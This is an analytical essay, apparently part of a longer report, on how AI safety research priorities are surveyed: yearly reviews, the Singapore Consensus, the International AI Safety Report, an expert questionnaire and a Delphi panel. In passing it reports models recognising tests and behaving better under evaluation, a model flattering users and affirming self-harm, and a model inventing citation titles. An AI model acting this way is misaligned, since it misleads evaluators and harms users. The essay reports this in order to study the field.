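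Comparisons of individual topics are harder still, because the team reorganised its headings. The 2023 edition had sections on understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. The first two were hard to separate. Activation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, appeared in both, with much the same people and papers. In 2025 the team replaced that division with one between black-box work, which mainly deals with a model's behaviour, and white-box work, which studies its internals. It also gave evaluations, which had shared the understanding section with interpretability, a section of their own. Someone who tracked the understanding heading from 2024 to 2025 would therefore see it disappear even though the research continued. Other maps of the field use different divisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on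 Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, begins with risk assessment.

The 2025 review also changed how it groups research into agendas. Several earlier entries were named after an organisation or a professor, such as the Krueger Lab, run by David Krueger, who also helped to lead the 2024 survey. The 2025 team says its agendas are "less charisma-based" and more about types of solution. This is fairer to unknown researchers, who can now appear under the same heading as famous ones. But it also means that an agenda can disappear from the list because the team merged it with another, even if people are still working on it.

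Renaming can have the same effect. *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, listed debate in its "graveyard" with a note that the idea now went by other names. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge a question too hard to answer directly. By 2025 debate had an entry again. One reader in 2023 was very surprised not to find iterated amplification, a well-known proposal for supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to check. The same graveyard listed it as having turned into something else.

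The 2025 team tried to derive headings from the papers themselves, as Kirchner and colleagues had. It asked an AI system to revise the taxonomy from the bottom up, but judged that the results "weren't very good". The team may well be right, since software that sorts papers by their wording can group projects that use the same technique but have opposite aims. But the people judging the results had drafted the existing headings, so a grouping that cut across those headings would probably have looked wrong to them even if it was useful. The team plans to look at more specialised methods.

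### Corrections from readers

Each edition invites readers to point out mistakes, and many have. Gavin guessed that the first edition contained more than ten inaccurate claims. One researcher it credited with a grant replied that he had received no money. The 2024 team found it hard to show funders what had already been paid for, and by 2025 the review no longer collated public funding figures. That was a loss, because Gavin had opened the series by arguing that nobody can improve how resources are allocated without knowing the current allocation.

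The process works best for people who already read the forums. A researcher included in the 2023 edition noticed he was missing from the next one and mentioned it in a comment, and the team restored his section. Someone at a university who had never heard of the review could not have done the same, so such corrections tend to fill gaps where the list was already fairly complete.

Some errors still go uncorrected. In 2023 a reader pointed out that the review had listed a comment by Nate Soares as a critique of one agenda when it was a summary of that agenda. The 2024 edition contained the same mistake, and the reader reposted the earlier correction.

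The most worrying complaint about the 2025 edition came from a commenter who appears to work at AE Studio, a company listed in the review. The commenter reported that the titles of all three outputs in the company's entry were invented, although the links led to real work. The entry also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a web address that looked like a language model's placeholder. The team had used a model to extract details such as titles, and says it closely watched and reviewed the results. When another reader asked how much AI assistance had gone into the post, the team answered that it had written the whole review itself and pointed to its notes on how it had used language models. The team could have written the review itself and still published invented titles, if a model filled them in and nobody compared them with the linked pages. The complaint covers one of about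 70 entries, and the commenter didn't know whether others had the same fault. Automatically comparing each listed title with the title of the linked page would catch most errors of this type.

One reader told the team not to publish a 2024 edition, because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The team disagreed but put a warning near the top of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* that "activity is not the same as progress". Another reader, in 2023, wanted a far more opinionated survey that would describe every agenda from a single point of view and identify the assumptions each depends on. Such a survey would make disagreements easier to see, but writing it would require understanding each agenda in depth, and two hours per entry isn't enough for that.

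A third reader predicted that the 2023 list would be a rare moment of clarity, because it was now subject to "optimization pressure". Once newcomers and funders use a list to decide what to work on or pay for, researchers have a reason to describe their work in whatever way gets it listed. The later editions include no test of whether this has happened. Researchers could benefit from doing it under the 2025 rules, though, because adding the phrase "AI safety" to an abstract is enough to get a paper into the pool of candidates.

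No 2026 edition had appeared by early October 2026, but the previous three came out in November or December. The team has said it is considering replacing the yearly post with a continuously updated list. Readers would get newer information, but they could compare one year with the next only if the team also kept dated copies.

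## Conferences and panels that publish a consensus

People who convene a conference usually circulate a draft, collect comments, and publish the revised text as a common view. The yearly reviews describe who is working on what, without claiming that anybody agrees about it. The main example of a published consensus in AI safety is the Singapore Consensus, in its 2025 and 2026 editions. The closest comparison is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence about AI capabilities and risks rather than listing open problems. The Singapore Consensus drew on it for its first draft, and governments nominate a panel to advise on the report.

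### How the Singapore Consensus was made

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Rather than wait for the next summit, in India a year later, Singapore's government held its own conference on 26 April. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the conference, said Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*).

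The committee of eight that prepared the consultation draft included Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the draft drew on the Safety Report and 13 other frameworks, including the 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues and documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The organisers sent the draft in advance to all participants, who commented on it in writing and at the one-day meeting. The writers revised it over several rounds. Tegmark was also one of the five writing coordinators, and two of the others worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency.

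The finished text appeared on 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. Some of the feedback presumably arrived beforehand, but the schedule left little time to reconsider the structure.

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the official event page, gives 17 to 19 May, perhaps because it counts a day of events before the main conference. This time the writers started from the 2025 text. A steering committee of 14 replaced the planning committee, keeping all eight of its members and adding six. Four of the six had taken part in 2025, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The new edition is dated July 2026, so the writers had at least six weeks after the meeting to work on it.

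The other participants changed much more. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list 90-odd contributors outside the committee, writers and secretariat, and only about one in five of them was also on the 2025 list. The whole secretariat and five of the seven writing coordinators came from three organisations: IMDA; Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group; and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks and that Tegmark represents on the committee. Participants who came only in 2026 were therefore commenting on a text that a fairly stable group had written a year earlier and was now revising.

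### What "broad consensus" can mean without a vote

Both editions state, in nearly the same words, that the aim was to find "broad consensus". They describe rounds of feedback but don't mention a vote, a minimum level of support for including an item, or any record of dissent. They also don't explain how the organisers chose whom to invite.

Without a vote, "broad consensus" could mean that nearly everyone supported each priority, or that the writers read the comments and judged no objection serious enough to remove anything. The published process fits the second meaning at least as well as the first. Suppose a draft has 30 priorities and each of 100 participants comments on the three they know best, so that each priority gets ten commenters on average. If four of those ten think a priority is misconceived and the writers respond by softening a sentence, the priority stays in the text as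 a point of broad consensus. The other 90 participants never considered it, but a reader will probably count them as supporters.

A third possibility is that the Consensus grew by adding participants' suggestions. Song and colleagues tried to include the terms and research topics that people from universities, companies and civil society suggested, and it is easier to satisfy a participant by adding a topic than by deleting someone else's. A text that grows this way will contain most of what the participants care about, rather than only what they all agree on. This would explain why the Consensus covers so many topics, from the curation of training data to the response to incidents, and why it doesn't rank them.

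The lack of a ranking makes claims about urgency hard to check. In a policy note at the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list the research directions "experts judge most urgent" in each of seven areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety. Participants may well have made such judgments in the discussions, but readers can't look up how many of them thought a direction urgent or what they were comparing it with. O'Brien and colleagues' questionnaire was small, but it did produce scores.

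The organisers also set out to find agreement. The event's website, Singapore Conference on AI, gives the aim of the 2025 document as "to demonstrate substantial consensus" about important areas of technical research. A host that wants rivals to cooperate has good reason to look for common ground, but this aim makes the document weak evidence of how much the participants agreed. If they had disagreed badly, they would probably still have produced a text with the same title, but a vaguer one.

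The process still has some value, because over 100 people, many from competing organisations, saw a draft and allowed the organisers to print their names. That makes a foolish entry less likely, as a long author list does. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. Bengio and colleagues are less careful in the 2026 summary, where they welcome a high level of expert agreement "across global companies, countries, and institutions". The feedback rounds could show that individuals from those places found the text acceptable, but not that the institutions did or how strongly anyone agreed.

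### Problems that rivals can share

Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI and exclude research on policy. Within that scope, they identify "areas of mutual interest". The 2025 edition defined these as research products and information that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, and the 2026 edition loosened the definition slightly to those on which developers could collaborate with minimal risk of losing out. Both editions use the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety.

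One example from 2026 is a shared filter that removes child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. Developers can easily pass on such a filter, and none of them gains from having the material in its data. Another example is the risk threshold, a measured level of danger at which a developer has to act. Other examples are risk evaluations and ways to verify what a developer has done.

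This approach may favour problems on which companies and states can easily agree. If two problems matter equally but work on one would expose a company's trade secrets, the other is easier to present as a shared interest. Bengio and colleagues largely concede this, since they expect mutual interest to hold "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

The 2026 text contains a good deal that companies must have disliked, though, which suggests that the committee wasn't avoiding discomfort. It warns that a major biological attack carried out with AI's help may be possible within months or years. It names OpenAI as a company whose tests failed to catch a model that flattered users and affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Like the 2025 text, it gives the assessment of loss of control its own section. It also asks for ways to tell outside authorities when a company's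 internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

A better explanation is that agreeing on what to research commits people to very little. A Meta employee and an Alibaba employee are both on the 2026 list, and both companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Both employees can agree that somebody should study how to stop people from removing the safeguards in such models without obliging either company to hold a model back. The real disagreements are about who must do what while the research is unfinished, and the document leaves most of them out because it excludes policy research.

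The writers think that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable when they don't. If they are right, one of the most valuable open questions is how to create those incentives, but that question is outside the scope. The writers do list a related topic as a research priority, the internal processes that lead companies to leave out safeguards. A researcher could study this as safety engineering, but may well find that the company was in a hurry to release a product, in which case the remedy is again a question of policy.

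### What changed in the second edition

The 2025 edition had three main parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to cope when prevention fails, was the last subsection of the third part. In 2026 it became a fourth part, with sections on monitoring AI across society, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents.

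Three other subjects gained prominence. One is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which matters because the model may then behave better than it would in use. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which the writers estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The third is agents, the subject of a companion report whose ten principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

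New evidence explains much of this. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. They also cite Anthropic's account of how attackers misused its model in 2025 for a largely automated series of cyberattacks, and the later jump in cyber capability with Claude Mythos Preview. The people who met in April 2025 had none of this evidence, and any competent committee would have had to respond to it.

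New participants are a weaker explanation for most of the changes. They made up most of the commenters, but the steering committee kept its old core, and three of the five earlier writing coordinators kept their role. The change they are most likely to explain is the companion report on agents, which draws on material from frontier developers and describes its subject as meeting a pressing need of industry. The 2026 contributors also included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, companies with nobody on the 2025 list. A meeting with more companies that sell agents would probably be more interested in how to manage agents, but agents had become so widespread by then that the earlier participants might have asked for the same thing.

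The people who stayed also had their own research interests. Stephen Casper, a writing coordinator in 2025 and a lead writer in 2026, has published a lot on open-weight models. The 2026 subsection on making those models safer cites 2025 work by him and his co-authors six times. He was an obvious person to write about the subject, and open-weight models did become more capable that year, but a lead writer with a different specialism might have written a shorter subsection.

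Evidence explains the promotion of societal resilience least well. The writers justify it by pointing to a growing number of incidents, which they say show that prevention alone is insufficient. Yet they also think that existing methods could have prevented many of those incidents, which is an argument for making developers apply the methods. Getting developers to do so is largely a matter of policy, so resilience was perhaps the most natural conclusion that the scope allowed. The Singapore writers also had a precedent in the International AI Safety Report, which had added a section on societal resilience in February 2026, three months before the meeting.

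Metrology, the science of measurement, had its own subsection in the 2025 edition, and Song and colleagues wanted measurements of AI risk to be precise and repeatable. The 2026 edition has no such heading, and its key updates don't mention the change. The problem remains unsolved, and Bengio and colleagues still describe evaluation as an immature science. Someone comparing the two tables of contents could easily conclude that measurement had become less important, but the writers may have just moved the topic while merging sections.

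If the organisers published the participants' comments and the changes made in response, outsiders could see which additions came from participants and which from the drafters. Without those records, outsiders have to guess, in part, how much evidence, new participants and the drafters' interests each contributed.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support the International AI Safety Report, and they nominate the members of its Expert Advisory Panel. For the January 2025 edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) each nominated one member. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists them by country. Some were officials, such as the US member, from the Department of Commerce. Others were academics, and Japan's nominee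 came from Sony.

Nomination by governments brings in a wider range of countries than an organiser would by inviting people they know. Rwanda and Chile have one seat each, the same as China. But nomination also samples governments more than researchers. A government can choose a civil servant or a scientist it trusts, and is unlikely to choose a critic of its AI policy first. The panel therefore represents national differences well, but a researcher with an unpopular view about alignment has no particular way to get a seat.

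Bengio and the writing team have full discretion over the text, and the UK government, which set up the project, agreed that the scientists should be independent. The panel's role appears to have narrowed. In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), Bengio thanked the panel's members for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. In an October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorsed no particular policy. The full edition of February 2026 uses the same words.

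This arrangement protects the writers from a government that wants a sentence removed. It also means that a government's seat on the panel is not evidence that it accepts the conclusions. The January 2025 disclaimer goes further, stating that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. Readers learn that Bengio accepts ultimate responsibility for the report, but not whose judgment it represents.

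The October 2025 update counted 30 countries on the panel, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 and no longer includes the United States. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also puts the number of national governments behind the Safety Report at 29. American research is still well represented, because many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, but the report has lost a formal channel to the government of the country where several of the leading developers are based.

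### One signed dissent, then none

The 2024 interim report has a page headed "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat had sought the panel's consensus on the text, and they offered members who still disagreed the chance to have their views noted. One of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, accepted and had two notes printed.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the tone was too negative. He feared that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take less notice. In the second, he asked future editions to assess how generative AI affects areas such as education and democracy, and which regulations might reduce the harm. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments done before deployment, and called their absence a significant omission.

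Readers can compare the public notes with later editions. The January 2025 edition opened with a longer passage about the benefits of AI, including the statement that AI usually helps people and organisations to be more effective. This may have been a response to Seoighe, though others could have asked for it too. His second request was less successful in the long run. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It left broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments, including one by a new United Nations panel.

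The other 31 members may not have agreed with everything. A note in the interim report appears under the member's name and country, so an official might hesitate to put a national objection in print over a matter of tone. Others may have got what they wanted during the drafting.

Neither later edition lists a section for differing views in its contents. The table shows what replaced that section and how the role of companies changed over the same period.

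| Edition | Experts involved | Input from companies | How disagreement appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | Excluded, to avoid conflicts of interest | Two signed notes, and a joint statement that contributors disagree |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 14 firms listed as reviewers | The joint statement only |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 18 firms listed as reviewers | Ranges of outcomes, scenarios and forecasts |

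In the joint statement, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they didn't identify the questions or the sides. The corresponding introductory page in 2026 has no such sentence. There, the writers say that they consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate", but they don't say which feedback they rejected.

The text still contains disagreement. In 2024 Bengio reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2026 report treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as all plausible, drawing on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. A range of outcomes may be more useful to a policymaker than a list of who objected, but it doesn't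 show whether the field is evenly split or has a large majority with a few dissenters.

The Safety Report is nevertheless more open about disagreement than the Singapore Consensus because the two have different purposes. A review of evidence can simply report that experts are divided about a risk, which is harder in a text meant to show what people agree on.

### The case for these exercises, and who was missing

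The strongest argument for the Singapore meetings is the range of people who came. In 2026 the contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the four large Chinese companies, as well as officials from India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU. The Safety Report involves more countries, but Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among its industry reviewers in 2025, and the 2026 list includes no mainland Chinese companies. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University and a member of both Singapore committees, told Davies that the synthesis was a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation". Chinese and American researchers can cite a document that both groups helped write when they propose joint work, even if it is a poor measure of how much they agree.

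Speed is another advantage. A text that appears 12 days after a meeting can influence decisions that a journal article would come too late for. The Safety Report shows how quickly a slower process can fall behind. Its writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI had announced test results for a new model, o3, strong enough for Bengio to add a separate note. The October 2025 update was a way to publish more than once a year. But fast publication gives a busy participant less time to work out why a draft seems wrong.

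Governments can also use a short, agreed document more easily than a long survey. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials describe the Consensus as a shared roadmap and a common language for countries that want to coordinate their research. *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026) mentions offers to fund global research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. If those offers lead to grants, the wording of a heading in the Consensus could decide which proposals qualify.

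The host has interests too. Teo said that Singapore can't outspend the largest countries on AI and wants to attract companies by being a place where people trust the technology, so safety is part of its "value proposition". This interest is visible in the 2026 text, which describes worries about the reliability and security of agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption. Someone who thinks that companies are adopting agents too quickly would describe the same research problem differently. They might propose identical work but would disagree about when it was finished, because they would want enough evidence to decide whether agents should be deployed at all, rather than enough to go ahead with deployment.

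Some of the clearest published criticism of who takes part comes from insiders. Teo asked the AI community to broaden participation, arguing that a few countries shape the most advanced systems while many more will feel the effects. The IMDA officials wrote that Southeast Asia has governance needs beyond the priorities in the Consensus, and that research should consider regional needs. Bengio acknowledged in 2024 that the interim report had used expert input from very few civil society organisations, and invited more for the next edition. These admissions are welcome, but they come from people who already had a say, and tend to concern the representation of countries and sectors more than schools of thought.

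The contributor lists have other gaps. Neither Singapore list includes anyone listed under a US federal agency, although many Americans took part in both years. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about alignment, took part in 2025, as did Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be working against their developers. Neither they nor anyone else listed under those organisations appears in 2026. They may have declined or been unavailable. Their absence matters because people with unusual views about which problems are hardest are the most likely to object to a consensus text, and a process without a vote or a record of dissent depends on participants raising objections.

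The organisers call the Consensus a living document and accept comments from anyone, including researchers who did not attend. But the committee has kept most of the main headings for two editions.

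## Questionnaires and Delphi panels

A questionnaire can record how many people supported each item and how strongly, which the Singapore process did not do. A participant who thinks a priority is misconceived can give it one out of five without persuading a drafting committee. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the survey by O'Brien and colleagues in May 2025. The survey's organisers believed it was the first to rank a comprehensive list of technical research areas by expert judgment.

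### How IAPS collected the ratings

The list had 105 areas in 20 categories. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise, read a short description of every area in them, and said how much they agreed with the two statements described in the first section. One statement was that solving the area's problems would make harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion much less likely (importance), and the other was that spending $10 million on the area over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability).

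Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and respondents could skip an area or answer "I don't know". The organisers then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability and called the product the area's "promise", which could be at most 25.

The importance question measures agreement, not the size of the benefit. One person may be sure that solving an area's problems would cut the risk by a tenth, and another that solving a different area's would cut it by half, yet both may tick "strongly agree". The scale can separate areas that people think matter from areas they think don't, but it is much worse at ranking the areas near the top, which is the information a funder most wants.

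The budget in the tractability question also strongly affects the ranking. Access control and interface hardening, which restricts who can reach a model and how, tied for third in importance with a score of 4.75. It scored only 2.75 for tractability, so it fell to 44th of the 76 areas in the final ranking. A government that could spend several hundred million dollars over a decade would have little reason to rule it out because of that low score. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly list important but less tractable areas separately.

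The organisers contacted 470 researchers in December 2024, and in February they wrote to 45 more in categories with few answers. By early March, 53 people, about one in ten of those invited, had rated at least one area. They made 546 assessments, about ten per person but only five per area.

Forty-three of the 53 respondents answered questions about themselves. About half were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or at non-profits. Only one worked mainly for a government, and 84 per cent gave machine learning or computer science as their main field. O'Brien and colleagues call the respondents "53 diverse experts" in an abstract for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, a description that fits their employers much better than their disciplines.

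### How far one answer moves the ranking

The top-ranked area was "emergence and task-specific scaling patterns", the attempt to forecast which abilities will appear as developers make models larger. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5. Four people rated its tractability, with an average of 4.25, and multiplying the two ratings gave a score of 21.25.

If one of the three had answered 3 ("neutral"), average importance would have been 4.33 and the score 18.4, below the 19.13 of the fifth-ranked area, tests of models' hacking ability. The table gives the results for other answers, with everyone else's ratings unchanged.

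| One respondent's answer on importance | Average importance | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the actual answer) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| 4 | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| 3 | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| 2 | 4.00 | 17.00 | Joint 14th |

A lower rating would have been reasonable. One respondent worried that research on this subject could also speed up dangerous capabilities, which might offset its safety benefits. At least one person rated the area's tractability but not its importance. If that person had given its importance a 3, the area would have tied with the hacking tests.

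Six of the ten highest-scoring areas had only three or four importance ratings. More ratings reduce the error, but it can still be large enough to affect the ranking. Tools for monitoring AI agents came fourth, with nine ratings on each question and close agreement among the raters. Even if we treat those nine people as a random sample, the standard error of the score (the typical error from having asked these nine and not another nine) is roughly 1.4 points, which is as large as the gap between fourth place and eighth.

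O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as "directional". Readers can therefore rely on large gaps between areas that many people rated. For example, detecting a model's hidden capabilities scored 18.59 with 16 raters, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (training a model on another model's judgments) scored 8.68 with ten. No single answer could have reversed that order. But directional results don't show that experts prefer the first-ranked area to the fifth, and they don't justify dividing a budget in proportion to the scores.

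The organisers make their recommendations with more confidence than the caveat supports. They advise funders with less than $10 million to support tests of dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight tools and multi-agent testbeds, because they consider these highly promising, underfunded and backed by "strong expert consensus". But the five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th. The organisers may have been thinking of agent monitoring, which ranked much higher. The questionnaire also had no question about how much money each area already had. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the evidence of underfunding from respondents was that 5 of the 31 who favoured such work named a lack of funding for top talent as the main bottleneck. In the summary on the institute's website, O'Brien and colleagues repeat the advice but omit the caveat.

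### Rating one's own field

Respondents rated only the categories they chose, so each category had its own set of raters. Comparing two categories therefore partly means comparing two groups of people, one of which may be more generous in its ratings.

O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that every area of multi-agent interaction reached the top 30, which they interpret as growing concern about the subject. The three areas with "multi-agent" in their names each had seven importance ratings, probably from the same seven people, because respondents worked through whole categories. The views of seven people with expertise in multi-agent systems are weak evidence that the wider field considers the subject important.

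The low scores for theory have the same problem. The organisers report a clear divide between practical evaluation, near the top, and theoretical work, near the bottom, but only three people rated each of the four areas in the category on the theory of deep learning. The average importance ratings for these areas were between 2 and 2.67, so people don't always rate the fields they know highly. These raters may value the theory as basic science without expecting it to prevent 100 deaths.

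The effect of self-rating is impossible to measure here, because the survey was anonymous and the organisers didn't ask respondents which areas they worked in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking this in future. They also argue that having everyone rate their own specialities makes the bias more uniform. That would help if all specialists inflated their scores by the same amount, but the theory group's harsh ratings make this doubtful.

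Self-rating also weakens the survey's most encouraging result. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both questions, which the organisers call a strong signal for well-resourced funders. But respondents rated about ten areas each. Suppose they found only one area in three both important and tractable, and that their ratings of different areas were unrelated. The chance of finding at least one such area among ten is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 98 per cent, which comes to 52 people out of 53. The exact match is luck, because the real respondents varied in how many areas they rated, but we would expect about the same result from fairly sceptical people.

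They had also chosen the categories themselves. A specialist who gave no area high marks would more or less have to think that their own subject was unimportant or that $10 million wouldn't help it. People who think that have often changed subjects already, and those who haven't are probably less inclined to fill in a questionnaire about funding it.

### Agreement, and splits that an average hides

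An appendix to the survey reports the variance of the ratings, which measures how much they differed. The five areas with the lowest variance included detecting hidden capabilities, monitoring agents and checking whether interpretability methods work. O'Brien and colleagues say all five concern evaluation, monitoring or detection. Some of this agreement arises because ratings that average close to 5 have little room to differ. Even so, the survey's best-supported finding is probably that sixteen people gave similar ratings to detecting hidden capabilities.

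Respondents disagreed most about the importance of building AI systems whose safety someone could formally verify, a subject that Anwar and colleagues had left out of their survey. Twelve people rated it 3.92 on average, but their answers were split. The average and variance together imply that seven or eight people answered 5, three or four answered 1 or 2, and nobody answered 3.

The second-largest disagreement was over feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability. Its average importance rating was 3.43, a little above neutral, but the same calculation shows that none of the seven raters was neutral. Four or five agreed that the work was important and two or three disagreed. A multi-author survey would probably list it as an open problem, and readers could not tell that about a third of the specialists thought it unimportant for preventing severe harm.

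O'Brien and colleagues found that respondents disagreed most about building safety mechanisms and least about evaluating risks. This is plausible, because people who expect different remedies to work can still agree that someone should evaluate the risks. A process that favours agreement will therefore tend to favour risk evaluation, even if a disputed remedy would do more good.

### Missing areas

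The organisers excluded 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question. This removed five of the 20 categories from the ranking entirely: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. This happened even though the organisers had spread their invitations roughly evenly across the categories and written again to people in those with few responses.

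They suspect that the many machine-learning academics in the sample favoured topics popular in their own field. The wording may also have contributed. A researcher who studies biased hiring software might find it hard to say whether her work would prevent more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, and give up.

These absences don't imply low ratings. One excluded area was "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI". About six months after the IAPS survey closed, a different and much larger panel began assessing AI risks, and it placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe.

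Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that the list lacked. Nobody could rate them, because the survey had only one round.

### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise their own answers. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague. Sharing reasons is meant to remove disagreements caused by different understandings of a definition, so the disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

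*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind with the larger panel, 272 experts from 37 countries. They assessed 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them (79 per cent) completed all three.

The organisers recruited in four ways: invitations to people in their database, nominations by participants, a public self-nomination form, and outreach through professional networks. They could track only the first two. Through these they invited 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Every participant had to report at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

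Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their area of expertise. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in areas such as privacy and democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario up to 2030, and again for one in which governments and companies adopt pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity on the five-point scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

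| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

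The average severity scores of these five risks are within 0.05 of each other, so their order means very little. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and for five of them even with pragmatic measures.

### What the panel did and didn't agree on

Saeri and colleagues counted an item as reaching consensus only if at least 90 per cent of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. They applied this test to questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The panel judged AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators. Agreement was strongest at the extremes. Of the items where the median answer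 on an actor's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent passed the test, compared with 14 per cent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

The organisers did not apply the test to the chances of catastrophe. These are averages, and the organisers report that experts' estimates diverged sharply. The 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities averages the estimates of about 120 of the 272 experts, because only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated it. For environmental harm, there were only 34.

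One question went to the whole panel, and it asked each panellist to choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 27 per cent of panellists listed it. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 per cent of the lists. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five when specialists rated severity, but not when the whole panel chose its concerns. People's reliance on AI systems they shouldn't trust ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the whole panel's concerns. The two questions were different, so the comparison isn't a clean test of self-rating, but the IAPS survey had no check of this kind.

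Repeated rounds can also make a panel look more united without persuading anyone, if people who hold unusual views tire of defending them and leave. Fifty-eight people didn't complete all three rounds. To save time, the organisers filled in each person's previous answers in advance, which probably reduced dropout but also made it easy to leave answers unchanged. The main text of the study doesn't compare the first round with the last, so readers can't tell how much the exchange of reasons changed people's answers, but the data are public and somebody could check.

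The summaries of comments could influence panellists too, who saw them alongside the comments themselves and charts of the ratings. In the example that Saeri and colleagues reproduce, a language model wrote the summary. It describes the experts as divided between those who consider misalignment unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" and those who find it implausible with current designs. A busy panellist might read only the summary, and then its emphasis would matter nearly as much as the comments.

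The sample was broader than the IAPS survey's, but it still consisted of volunteers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than other experts. About 79 per cent of those who gave a location were in North America or Europe, and only nine panellists said they worked for a frontier developer. Many panellists became co-authors of the paper. Its 188 authors include Stephen Casper, who co-wrote several of the surveys described earlier.

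### A ranking of risks is not a research agenda

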